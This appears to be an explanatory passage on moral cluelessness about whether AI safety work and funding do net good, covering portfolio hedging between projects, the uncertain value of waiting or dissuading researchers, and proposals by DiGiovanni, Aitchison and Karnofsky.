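Some research may avoid the problem altogether. In an earlier forum exchange, one researcher argued that many technical safety publications do good under some plausible beliefs and no harm under any. One example was an analysis of what happens if a programmer's sign error reverses a system's goal. The other participant agreed that harmless work was possible but thought nearly all real projects involved trade-offs. They disagreed mainly about how much of the field involves such trade-offs, and they could make progress by going through projects one by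 one.

Funders can also combine projects that fail in different circumstances. Suppose an engineering project is worth +3 if spillovers are small and −2 if they are large, while a campaign for slower AI development is worth −1 if spillovers are small and +3 if they are large. Either project alone could do net harm, but splitting the money equally between them gives a positive result in both cases (+1 if spillovers are small and +0.5 if they are large).

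Persuading people to abandon safety work could also do either good or harm. If a researcher's project could be worth anything from −2 to +3, then talking them out of it could be worth anything from −3 to +2. Waiting is uncertain in the same way. Saving money until the situation is clearer keeps options open, but the money may come too late if dangerous AI is near, and other donors may follow the example and hold back grants that would have helped.

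People who accept DiGiovanni's conclusion can still act on other values. He points out that it undermines only reasons that depend on adding up all consequences for everyone, so honesty and compassion matter as much as before. A safety researcher can refuse to exaggerate what a method achieves, or decline to build a more dangerous system, without knowing the total effect. People can also set aside the consequences that nobody can weigh and decide on the rest. DiGiovanni notes that this arguably favours causes with near-term benefits. Within AI it would favour work that protects people from today's systems, such as making a chatbot less likely to help someone commit fraud.

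*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (Aitchison, 2026) proposes starting with the reasons for and against a particular action instead of its effect on the welfare of the whole world. In *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, a judge argues that any plausible morality must give some weight to consequences, since saving two drowning children is better than saving one. The judge says defenders of proposals like Aitchison's must therefore explain why they can count those consequences and stop there without ignoring others that matter just as much.

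Karnofsky's career advice doesn't depend on resolving this question. He suggests that people pick several options that seem like they could each be the best, then choose the one that suits them and that they have the energy to pursue. He thinks those who want to be more confident of doing good should aim for something smaller in scope, such as farm animal welfare or global poverty.
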